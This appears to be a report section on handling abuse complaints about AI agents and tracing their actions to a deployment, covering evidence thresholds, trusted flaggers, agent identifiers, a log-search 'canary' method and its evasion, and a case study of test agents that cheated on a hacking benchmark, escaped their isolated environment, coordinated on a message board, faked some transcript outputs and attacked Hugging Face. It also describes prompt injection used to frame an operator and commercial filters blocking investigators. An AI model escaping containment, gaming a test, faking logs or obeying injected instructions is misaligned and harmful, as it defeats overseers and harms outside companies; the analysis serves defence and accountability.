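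These percentages describe one company that did as little as it could, and the researchers decline to apply them to the hosting industry. The data also ends in 2020, before the Digital Services Act, ICANN's 2024 duty and today's AI agents. The researchers did not test whether each report was true, so some of the 97.4% without a notice may not have deserved one. The data may also lack some reports and responses that were deleted or made by telephone. The results are more useful for showing what gets a reluctant provider to act. A host that cares about its reputation might well read a clinic manager's email, but a harmful agent's operator can choose a host that doesn't care.

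### How long a response takes

The median delay of 48 hours covers only the reports that led the company to notify its customer. If ignored reports are counted too, the typical report never led to a notice. The delay also excludes the time customers often had to act after the notice, which was six hours for a botnet server that Spamhaus had listed and up to 24 hours for child abuse material. An agent that wakes every thirty minutes would wake 96 times in 48 hours, and 55 times in the 27.5 hours that botnet and denial-of-service reports took.

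Phishing and malware reports, which M3AAWG places in the middle of its scale, took 67.7 hours, almost three days. The figures omit some of the slowest cases because, for notices logged separately from the report, the search window excluded delays longer than two weeks.

Newer figures often measure the volume of abuse rather than the speed of the response. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 14,952 botnet command servers between January and June 2026, down 30% from the previous six months. It cautions that its ranking of networks by newly observed servers does not show how fast their abuse desks respond, and it separately ranks networks by servers still active. Under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), ICANN plans to pick registrars for review partly by how slowly they deal with abuse, instead of waiting for complaints.

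The Digital Services Act requires all but small hosting providers to publish each year how many notices they receive and their median time to act. These figures will help, but the median can be short even when many victims wait a long time. A provider that deals with 51 of 100 reports in an hour and leaves the other 49 for a month has a median of one hour. For harm that grows quickly, the share of reports still open after a day would be more informative.

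### Trusted reporters

A trusted reporter is a sender whose reports get priority because of its track record. M3AAWG recommended this in 2015, but said a trusted reporter's spam complaint should still wait behind a report of a denial-of-service attack. Relying on a reporter's record can save a lot of time. If 180 of its last 200 reports were correct, the provider can start with p at about 90% for the next one of the same kind, which exceeds the threshold for most reversible measures.

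Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator may designate an organisation as a trusted flagger if it has relevant expertise, is independent of online platforms, and reports diligently, accurately and objectively. Platforms must then prioritise its notices within its field. The flagger must publish a yearly report on its notices and their outcomes. If a platform shows that many notices were inaccurate or poorly supported, the regulator can open an investigation, and it suspends the flagger's status while the investigation lasts.

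The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) reports more than 70 designated trusted flaggers as of May 2026, including the Bank of Ireland for financial scams and Someturva for online harassment. Platforms are still responsible for checking each notice. A notice from Someturva could speed up a complaint about Fernhill's profile on a social network, but Article 22 binds only online platforms, so a company that merely rents out the server does not have to prioritise it. Bijmans and colleagues question why each country appoints its own flaggers for spam and malware, which are much the same everywhere.

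Giving a few senders priority can delay reports from everyone else. The clinic manager has no track record because she has never reported anything before. If staff spend the day on priority reports, her complaint may wait longer than it would have without a priority system. A provider can reduce this problem by setting aside some time for first-time reporters, especially those who attach evidence it can check.

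### False and malicious reports

Companies can also use false reports to attack a competitor. Netcraft and PhishLabs sell takedowns to clients with a genuine complaint, but a dishonest firm could sell the same service to anyone. It could easily file forty complaints under forty names and use a language model to word each one differently. Counting complaints is therefore a bad way to estimate p, and it was unreliable even before language models. Bijmans and colleagues matched a single notice to 1,575 automated spam reports that had arrived on the same day.

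Article 16 requires a name and an email address, but this deters only careless senders, since anyone can open a new mailbox. A provider can also ask the sender to answer a confirmation message or to prove control of the domain or server that was harmed. The booking company could easily prove control of its domain by placing a short code on its website. A display name is not proof of identity, since a stranger used one to take over an agent in an experiment by Shapira and colleagues.

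Penalties for false reports are also weak. Under Article 23 of the Act, a platform must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. It has to consider how many unfounded notices they sent, what proportion of their total these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what they intended. Someone who makes a single well-timed false accusation faces no suspension under this rule, and someone who sells takedowns can discard each identity before the warning arrives. The article does not bind hosting providers that are not platforms, though they can write a similar rule into their reporting terms.

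Independent confirmation is better evidence than repeated emails from the same sender, because a false reporter can send more emails but cannot write the provider's own records. Suppose the provider receives 100 anonymous complaints about floods of queries, and ten are true. It checks its traffic records for bursts at the times given and finds them for nine of the ten true complaints and, by coincidence, two of the 90 false ones. A match raises the probability that a complaint is true from 10% to 82% (nine in eleven), and the lack of a match lowers it to about 1% (one in 89).

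Accusations written by AI need the same treatment, even when the sender is sincere. Piscitello, in *Use Claude and Interisle's data to dive deep into cybercrime activities*, describes asking the AI model Claude to analyse malware statistics from the spring of 2026. Claude flagged several hosting companies as likely shelters for criminals. When he asked for the basis, it replied that the conclusion was an inference the data did not directly confirm. He then investigated three of the companies with better data and found that only one fitted the description. Another had enough malicious activity to be on a Spamhaus blocklist, and he found no direct evidence to justify the label for the third.

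Agents make possible a kind of false report that ordinary checks will miss, in which the reporter causes the harm. A competitor could email Fernhill's agent with hidden instructions to write to a certain address every five minutes, then report the messages that arrive. The messages and their headers would be authentic and would match the provider's records. A short pause might still be right, since the agent is misbehaving, but the provider would no longer have a good case for terminating Fernhill's account once it saw the competitor's email.

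### What a report about an agent should add

A report form for agents should therefore include what the reporter sent as well as what they received. It should also cover the pace and persistence of the agent's activity, which determine how urgent the case is and whether a mild measure could work. The following fields would supplement the explanation, location, identity and good-faith statement in Article 16.

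| Field | Example from the clinic manager | Use to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| First and latest event, with time zone | 22:10 to 03:55, UTC+1 | Finding the right customer, and whether the harm continues |
| Counts over time | 4 messages by midnight, 12 more by 2 a.m., 24 more by 4 a.m. | Estimating how fast the harm grows |
| Original messages with full headers, or raw logs | All forty emails as files | Matching them with the provider's records |
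| Everything the reporter sent to the agent | Two replies asking it to stop | Spotting provocation or hijacking |
| Effect of blocking it or asking it to stop | Text messages began after she blocked the mailbox | Judging whether a lesser measure will hold |
| Every account and address it used | A mailbox, a phone number, a social network profile | Finding other companies that can confirm the report |
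| What the agent claimed about itself | That it works for Fernhill | A lead to check, since the agent may be wrong |
| Access it still has to the reporter's systems | None | Telling the reporter what to revoke at once |

A reporter who runs a website could also mention any distinctive text the agent read there, which may let a model vendor find the session in its logs.

Few victims reporting harm in the middle of the night will be able to fill in every line of the form. The provider could require only the times, the original messages and the reporter's own replies, then look for the missing facts itself, as ICANN expects of registrars. If it uses a language model to sort incoming reports, it should treat the attached messages as untrusted. They may contain the same hostile instructions that hijacked the agent, and a model that followed them could close the ticket or suspend the wrong customer.

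## Linking harmful actions to one deployment

Even a complete report from the clinic manager cannot identify which of the model vendor's accounts was behind her forty messages. The vendor probably has drafts of all forty stored under Fernhill's account, but it runs thousands of sessions at once and has no reason to look at this one. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat attribution as a search problem in which the victim knows what to look for but the vendor holds the logs.

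Investigators can already make this link by hand, by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders. The attack on Hugging Face was attributed only when that company's findings were connected with OpenAI's. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for single incidents but doubt that it can keep up with agents. They point to the catalogue of software flaws maintained by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. The comparison is loose, but tracing an agent by hand should if anything be slower, because cataloguing a flaw rarely requires another company's private records.

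### What ordinary records prove

The table ranks the usual records by how closely they can tie a harmful act to one deployment.

| Record | What it can prove | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Model logs | A session under one account read certain text and produced certain drafts | A draft is not a sent message, and many people may share the account |
| Server records | One customer's machine sent the traffic when the harm occurred | Several agents may run on the machine, or an intruder may be using it |
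| Access tokens and API keys | Somebody used a particular credential at one service | Thieves copy credentials, and each one covers only that service |
| Network addresses | The traffic came from a certain network, and sometimes a certain customer | Addresses change hands, and many users can share one |
| Payment records | A certain person or company paid for the account | They reveal nothing about what the agent did, and the card may be stolen |
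| Declared name | The software claims to be a certain product | Anyone can use any name |

An access token is a credential that lets a program use an account without its password. Chan and colleagues note that a token cannot track an agent across services or link it to sub-agents, the helper agents it starts to do part of its work. If Fernhill's agent hands its text messaging to a sub-agent with a separate account, the token for the mailbox does not help find that sub-agent.

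The declared name is the User-Agent string, a short piece of text that browsers and bots send with each web request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed thirty prominent agents and found that only seven publish stable names and IP address ranges that a website can check. Six use browser-like names and residential or local IP addresses, which makes their traffic look human.

A second record strengthens the case only if it would not be wrong for the same reason as the first. Suppose the hosting provider finds a burst of traffic from Fernhill's server, and the model vendor finds a session under Fernhill's account that contains a plan for it. An intruder who broke into the server could have produced both records, because an agent's software often stores its model key on its own server. In that case, the records would still identify the right server and account to suspend, but Fernhill would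 not be the culprit.

### Agent identifiers

Chan and colleagues propose two additions to these records. Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it to someone with good grounds to ask. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running instance. If the clinic manager and the booking company saw the same ID, they would know they were dealing with the same agent. An ID could also link sub-agents to the agent that started them and let a provider stop one instance without stopping everything else on the account.

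An ID that anyone could copy would be no better than a declared name, so these schemes rely on digital signatures. The sender signs each request with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature against a public key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, which does this for web requests. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes signed credentials that would tie an agent to a legal entity, modelled on the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. Of the agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index*, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Its signature confirms which product sent a request but not which user was behind it, so a website would still need OpenAI's help to find the user.

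A valid signature does not show that a language model was involved, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* points out. It also does not show that the agent is reliable, which *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats as a separate question from who is acting and with what authority. The signer may also have stolen the ID. An unusual action is weak evidence of theft, because an agent can act differently each time it receives the same prompt. *AI Identity* (2026) rejects behaviour as a sign of identity for this reason.

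The larger problem is that these schemes are voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that they fail when an agent does not identify itself. Honest agents may lose access to sites by identifying themselves. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, sent 10,000 popular websites requests that differed only in the declared name. Sites refused 21% of requests that used the name ChatGPT-User and 0.5% of those that used Firefox. A genuine Anthropic service, which sites could verify by its network address, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' unverified copy of it. Verifiable IDs could therefore attract honest operators by getting them better access, but they would do little about a malicious operator who claims to be a person with a browser.

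Identifiers can also narrow the search within a single customer's account with a vendor. A company that sells an AI product to thousands of people may send all their requests through one account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that such companies attach a scrambled code for each user, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how an intermediary can pass these codes on to several vendors. Without the codes, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access because of one user's suspicious activity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. However, the codes are optional, and a blocked user can get a new one by opening another account unless the company prevents it.

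### The canary protocol

The method of Chocron and colleagues requires no registration or cooperation from the operator. It uses a canary, which is a distinctive signal placed in something the agent will read. The vendor can later search its logs for this signal at the request of an authority it already knows and can authenticate, such as the police, a hosting provider or a platform's abuse team.

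Suppose the abuse team at the agent's mail service takes up the clinic manager's complaint. Closing the mailbox would not stop the text messages, so the team wants to find the account the agent uses with the model vendor. The team generates a random case number, and the manager includes it in a reply to the agent. When the agent's software passes her reply to the model, the number enters the vendor's logs.

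If an agent does not accept messages, the team has to place the canary where it expects the agent to go next, such as a booking page the agent queries every hour. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary, so the team learns nothing but also does not accuse anyone.

The team then records when the agent read the canary. In a live chat, this is the time of the message. A web page or file can send an alert when something opens it. Email is less precise, because an agent that wakes every thirty minutes may read a reply half an hour after it arrives. That delay means the team has to search more sessions.

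Next, the team sends the case number and the time window to every participating vendor. Each vendor searches the text sent to its models during that window. The search runs inside the vendor's systems, so the team does not see other customers' conversations.

Finally, the vendor produces a ranked list of matching sessions and accounts. Chocron and colleagues want people in the vendor's abuse or legal process to review the matches before anyone acts on them. A reviewer could open the top session and check whether it contains drafts of the messages the clinic manager received. The vendor can then warn or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authority for a legal investigation.

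An exact code, such as a case number, works very well if it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in their conversation and hacking tests. But ordinary processing can remove or change a code. Speech recognition may transcribe it incorrectly on a phone call, and an agent may drop it when shortening an old conversation to send to the model again.

An alternative is a semantic canary, which consists of meaning or style instead of particular characters. On a phone call it might be the caller's mood and topic, and on a website the page's purpose and layout. Because each property is common, the authority secretly picks a random combination. There are 142,506 ways to choose five properties from a list of thirty. The vendor uses a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the properties, and reports any session that has at least a set number of the chosen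 ones.

### Recovery and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on web agents that collect pages, cyber agents that attempt hacking exercises, and conversations. Recovery is the share of sessions with a planted canary that the search finds. The false-match rate is the share of sessions without a canary that the search wrongly reports as matches.

| Type of agent | Properties needed for a match | Recovery | False matches | Sessions without a canary |
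|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |
| Web, strict | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | About 200,000 |
| Conversation, strict | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 180,000 |
| Cyber, strict | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.80% | 150 |

The cyber figures are the least certain. One false match among 150 sessions changes the rate by about 0.7 percentage points, and all the sessions came from the same fifteen exercises. The conversations were synthetic, so real customers may produce a different rate of false matches. In the web and cyber tests, the text with canaries was also longer than the text without them. This gave the classifier more material, which may itself have raised recovery.

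In the harder of two evasion tests, at the looser settings, deliberate evasion lowered recovery to 93.9% for web agents, 71.4% for cyber agents and 19.2% for conversations. Evasion also hurt performance. In separate runs, evading cyber agents solved fewer than half as many exercises as they did with canaries alone. The recovery rates make the method much better suited to finding a careless operator like Fernhill than a careful fraudster who talks to victims. If a search for the fraudster finds nothing, the vendor has little reason to rule out its own customers.

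### One guilty session among 10,000

A high recovery rate does not mean that a match is probably right. Suppose 10,000 web-agent sessions were active in the time window and one of them is responsible. The looser search will find it 96.9% of the time. It will also match 10.6% of the other 9,999, or about 1,060 innocent sessions. The chance that any particular match is the right one is therefore

0.969 / (0.969 + 1,060) ≈ 0.1%.

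The strict search does much better because it has far fewer false matches, even though it misses the guilty session more often.

| Search | Expected correct matches | Expected innocent matches | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loose search | 0.969 | 1,060 | 0.1% |
| One strict search | 0.767 | 23 | 3% |
| Two independent strict searches | 0.588 | 0.05 | 92% |

A 3% chance is far too low to justify terminating an account, but the search has cut 10,000 sessions to about 24, which a person can read. Under the earlier figures for a one-hour pause, 3% would exceed the 1% threshold, so the vendor could justify pausing all 24 if a booking system were minutes from crashing. If the vendor had an hour, it should read the sessions first, because only the responsible session should contain the harmful queries.

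A second canary with a new random combination makes a false match less likely, since an innocent session would have to match twice by chance. But the second search could also miss the guilty session, and both searches find it only 59% of the time.

The 92% figure also assumes, doubtfully, that an innocent session that has matched once is no more likely than any other to match again. The list for web agents has 28 properties, and the strict search requires six of the seven chosen ones. A busy session in which the classifier finds 20 of the 28 will match about a third of all random combinations of seven. A session with only six will match about one in 54,000. The innocent sessions that match first are therefore mostly busy ones, which are likely to match again.

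Suppose 10% of the innocent sessions that match the first search also match the second. About 2.3 innocent sessions would remain, and the chance that a double match is right would fall from 92% to 20%. Chocron and colleagues report false-match rates only for single searches, so the rate at which innocent sessions match both is unknown. They also choose not to calculate the false-match rate for a combination of properties from the frequency of each one, because properties can occur together.

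A different kind of evidence makes a better second test. The reviewer could search the session's output for sentences from the clinic manager's messages, which an unrelated session would not be expected to contain. More precise timing also helps. If it narrowed the window from 10,000 sessions to 100, a single strict match would be right about 77% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the session that caused the harm is in this vendor's logs. If the chance that the agent uses this vendor is only 50%, two independent matches are right about 85% of the time instead of 92%. A team that sends the same request to many vendors should expect false matches from uninvolved vendors.

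### Missing logs

The method cannot trace an agent that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, if the model runs on the operator's own machines. If the model runs on a commercial service, the agent is still traceable because the service ties requests to accounts. For a self-hosted model, investigators must rely on server, network and payment records.

Logs also expire. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar limit for API customers, with up to two years for content that its safety systems flag. Thirty days is long enough for a newly placed canary, but a canary works only while the agent is still reading. If Fernhill's agent stopped three weeks ago after a day or so of harassment, the vendor can only search for the text of the old messages, and it has about nine days left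 to find the earliest of them.

Some customers have agreements under which the vendor stores no prompts or answers. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models because, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead set out a plan to offer zero retention. Under this plan, automated systems look for patterns of misuse, and staff learn only the type and severity of an alert. The customer keeps the text and can choose whether to share it, so investigators may have to rely on a suspect for the evidence needed to link harmful actions to its deployment.

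### Privacy and framing

Even a search conducted entirely within the vendor scans the sessions of thousands of people whom nobody has accused. The same technique could trace a whistleblower's agent as easily as a fraudster's. Chan and colleagues warn that even the threat of losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowing, and that leaked ID records could help attackers choose targets. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and keep an audit record. These safeguards depend on the vendor refusing improper requests, including those from governments.

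A canary match can also implicate an innocent operator, because it proves only that a session read the marked text. The clinic manager might paste the email thread into her own AI assistant to ask how to reply, and her session would then contain the case number too. A competitor who learned of the investigation could forward the marked email to another company's support agent. The false-match rates cover neither case, because they come from sessions that contained no canary.

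The team can reduce this risk by using a different code for each channel and telling as few people as possible. The vendor should also require evidence that links the session to the harm, such as drafts of the messages or commands that match the traffic. Evidence that a session read the canary is a lead, but should not be enough on its own for a suspension.

### Which account and who is to blame

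If the reviewer finds the case number and all forty drafts in a session under Fernhill's account, that is strong evidence about which account to suspend, but it does not establish who is to blame. If a hostile email redirected the agent, Chocron and colleagues still regard Fernhill's account as responsible for the session, but they regard the outside attacker as the proximate (direct) cause.

A reviewer who relies on the log can be wrong about who gave an instruction. The log might contain a message from "the owner" telling the agent to keep writing, but a stranger could have sent it under the owner's display name, as in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. The reviewer would need the mail or chat service's records to find out which account sent the message.

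Several companies can also share the blame for a harmful action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) considers an action that follows 30 reasoning steps and 12 tool calls. The developer, operator, user and toolmakers all contributed, and none is obviously responsible. According to the survey, attackers can also arrange an incident to make responsibility harder to assign.

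Sorting this out may take months, and the logs would normally expire long before then. A vendor that suspends Fernhill's account should therefore preserve the whole session, including the incoming emails from before the agent's behaviour changed. If one of them contains the hostile instructions, it may be the only evidence that clears Fernhill.

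## How long proof took in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Fernhill and its model vendor are separate companies, so a victim has to persuade one of them to search its records. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was both the operator and the model vendor. It had the logs it needed, but did not realise the agents were its own until nine days after they broke in.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these tasks were a major reason agents began looking for ways to cheat. The agents discovered one another through a package server, an internal machine they downloaded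 software from, and left messages there. Some then reached the internet through that server and attacked Hugging Face to try to learn more about the test.

### What each company knew

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's record, except for the time of the attack's last action. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes that time from Hugging Face's timeline.

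| Date | What happened | Who knew then | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents that were exchanging messages and moving around the internal network | OpenAI's on-call staff | OpenAI, by pausing the test |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Staff repairing the crashed package server opened a security incident and found that agents had taken administrator control | OpenAI's security staff | OpenAI, which took the server offline |
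| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI | OpenAI, by waiting |
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reached the internet through the rebuilt server | Nobody | OpenAI |
| 9 July, 08:30 | An agent ran code in an application that a customer kept on Modal, a cloud host | Nobody, on the published record | The customer, Modal or OpenAI |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent first obtained private data from Hugging Face's production systems | Nobody, although alerts fired during the attack | Hugging Face or OpenAI |
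| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face recorded the last action | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which had cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not whose agents they were | OpenAI, by searching its test logs |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI received an alert about other activity on its own systems | OpenAI | OpenAI, which began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | Both | OpenAI, which blocked the test |

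OpenAI's on-call staff had already noticed the agents' messages when they advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop the test. Eight days later, OpenAI admits, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board. They had the server rebuilt and its known flaws fixed, and within about a day of the restart an agent was on the internet.

The break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts roughly 17,600 actions by the agents, 44% of them on that day. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts, but the alerts did not rise in priority as they should have, so staff did not recognize them as parts of one attack while it was under way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with eventually connecting the signals. The company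 has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The two companies were in touch well before they understood they had a common problem. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. Fortune (2026) dates the first contact to 20 July, but that was the first about credentials OpenAI had found in its own investigation.

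### The length of each delay

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. The detection and containment figures below depend on that date. Several of the stages overlap, so their lengths do not add up to the total time.

| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by Hugging Face | First private data taken, 11 July | Detection, probably 13 July | 43 to 58 hours |
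| Containment by Hugging Face | Detection | Last recorded action, 13 July | At most 14 hours |
| Detection by OpenAI | Agent reaches the internet, 8 July | Alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Attribution | Last recorded action, 13 July | Link to OpenAI, 20 July | 6.4 to 7.4 days |
| Contact between companies | Public disclosure, 16 July | Exchange of evidence, 20 July | About 4 days |
| Decision by OpenAI | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | First tests stopped, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
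| Full shutdown | First tests stopped, 19 July | Last model version shut down, 29 July | 9 to 10 days |

Both companies acted to stop the harm they could see before they had traced the attack to its source. Hugging Face shut the agents out a week before it learned whose they were, and OpenAI began stopping its tests the day before it connected them to the attack. Each company had found intruders on its own machines, and that was enough proof to act there.

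Attribution took a week, but little of that time was spent investigating. For 5.9 days after the last recorded action, no alert prompted anyone at OpenAI to look. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI linked the agents to the attack within 12 to 36 hours. It might not have done so then if the agents hadn't also attacked its own systems.

The delay in deciding was much shorter but still harmful. At 14:43 on 19 July, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's cloud systems. A precautionary pause within an hour of the alert would probably have prevented this.

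The danger lasted less than the nine or ten days that full shutdown took. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test from running and initially cut all outbound network access from the environment. It spent the remaining time finding every copy of the models. OpenAI reported the main model family shut down by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible on 25 July, and found another, little-used version on 29 July. An outside provider, which sees only its own part of a deployment, could not expect to do this faster.

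### The evidence that made the link

OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been storing files, including credentials for Hugging Face, in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel the credentials, Hugging Face said it had already cancelled two because its attacker had taken them. It added that its own investigation had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility through this request.

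The hostname is the strongest of the three matches, because it belonged to a machine in OpenAI's research environment and an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it. The other two are weaker because an unrelated attacker could have found the same information in public. The agents had found many Hugging Face credentials on public pages and the password to the Organization 1 account in a public archive. OpenAI concluded from the credential match only that a connection was possible. An outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have left all three traces, but OpenAI could rule that out from its own logs of the tests.

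None of this evidence depended on recognising the model. On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know whether its attacker used a hosted model or one that anyone can download. If Hugging Face had found the hostname by 17 July, it could have shared it with OpenAI that day, and OpenAI would probably have recognised its own server. A victim could also publish one-way fingerprints of stolen credentials, which would let other companies check for a match without learning the credentials. A canary search might have found the sessions too, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

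According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen credentials because the agents had encoded the rest. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, although it says such work would usually take days.

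Investigators also disagree about how far to trust the agents' logs. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that about 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results the agent had faked, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two findings are hard to reconcile, so an investigator should prefer records that an agent could not have written, as Hugging Face did when it checked the agents' logs against its own platform records.

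Uncertain evidence made the clean-up more expensive. The agents had scattered code from the test across Hugging Face's systems, and staff struggled to tell it from genuine malicious software. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that staff rebuilt any system they were unsure about, roughly a third of the company's infrastructure.

### What Modal could see

The agent launched the attack from a customer's application on Modal. The application was built to run code submitted by strangers, and anyone could use it without logging in. In Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), Modal's technology chief says that the agent exploited the customer's code and never broke into Modal itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face revised its account to make this clear.

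A host like Modal knows who its customer is and can normally see how much computing the customer's program uses and which addresses it contacts. The presence of strange code proved nothing, because the application was meant to run strange code. The application's connections were better evidence. At 22:59 on 12 July, agents connected it to Hugging Face's private corporate network, which a public testing tool has no obvious need to join. Modal does not describe in its statement what its monitoring showed.

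It also does not record when anyone closed the application. OpenAI's record shows agents running code there from 08:30 on 9 July, while noze gives 04:01, citing Hugging Face's timeline. Even counting from the later time, the agents had access to the application for at least 86 hours before they connected it to the corporate network.

To cut the application off, Modal needed good evidence that it was attacking somebody, but did not need to know who ran the agents. If blocking its outbound traffic for a day would have cost its owner $1,000, and letting the attack continue would have cost Hugging Face $99,000, then blocking would have been justified once the probability of an attack exceeded 1%. A complaint with matching times and addresses would easily meet that threshold. A host that insisted on identifying the culprit first would have found only its own customer, who had left an application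 open but had attacked nobody. That carelessness might justify requiring a login, but hardly closing the whole account.

However, acting on complaints would not have saved much time, because Hugging Face could not report the attack before noticing it, and once it did, it cut off the agents itself. Only Modal or its customer could have closed the launchpad sooner, through their own monitoring. That would have hindered the agents but might not have stopped them, because they also sent instructions through more than a hundred disposable addresses on public services and could still get out through OpenAI's package server.

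Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the launchpad while fighting off the attack and used them to reconstruct the 17,600 actions, according to a passage Schneier quotes. If Modal had responded to an early complaint by deleting the application and its data, it could have destroyed the best record of the attack. Blocking the application's network connection and preserving its data would have done as much to stop the harm.

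### Why stopping one agent was not enough

OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. When one agent found working credentials or a way in, it posted them for the others, so ending that agent's run would have left them on the board.

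Something close to this experiment happened by accident around the start of 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time for reasons the investigators could not establish. By that morning, all the central coordinators they had identified had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but Hugging Face still recorded 3,892 actions on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, and agents copied its private source code after the coordinators had stopped.

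Ending the attack would have required cleaning the package server as well as shutting down every agent. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator control. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders therefore disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

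Proving each agent's part before stopping it would have taken too long. One person reading 700 transcripts at ten minutes each would need about 117 hours, longer than the attack lasted. But the agents shared a test and a server, and evidence about those was enough to justify stopping the whole group. Most of the agents had never joined the board, so a blanket stop interrupted many that had done nothing wrong. That was acceptable for test runs, which no customer depended on. A vendor whose customers used the same model would need narrower grounds, such as a shared account or shared instructions.

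OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators concentrated on the days from 7 July onwards, which the figures mainly cover. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and acknowledge that a small part of the activity is missing. Even if the count were far off, stopping one agent would not have been enough, because the board continued to work after its coordinators stopped.

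### Did earlier signals justify an earlier stop?

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes, with the benefit of hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the company was not monitoring its tests properly. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so models could come out on time. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also raises the issue of how foreseeable the attack was.

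The alerts that preceded the attack are easy to pick out in hindsight, so a fair assessment uses only what people knew at the time and also counts similar alerts that were false alarms. OpenAI's report does not give that count, which may be high because agents in a hacking test produce suspicious traffic by design. The employees' warning was a good reason to improve monitoring, but it did not identify a particular test that OpenAI should have stopped.

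On 27 June, though, the responders had more than an alert, because they had established that agents were using the package server in ways OpenAI had not intended. L, the harm that a pause would prevent, was still uncertain. Suppose a day's pause would have cost $50,000 in lost work and an attack on an outside company would cost $5 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than about one such alert in a hundred would lead to an attack that the pause would prevent. The responders could have thought the odds were at least that high without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. During a pause they might also have found the administrator accounts that agents had created the previous evening.

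A pause on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI found the compromise on 5 July and repaired the server, but agents escaped by another route soon after the tests resumed. The same could easily have happened after an earlier repair.

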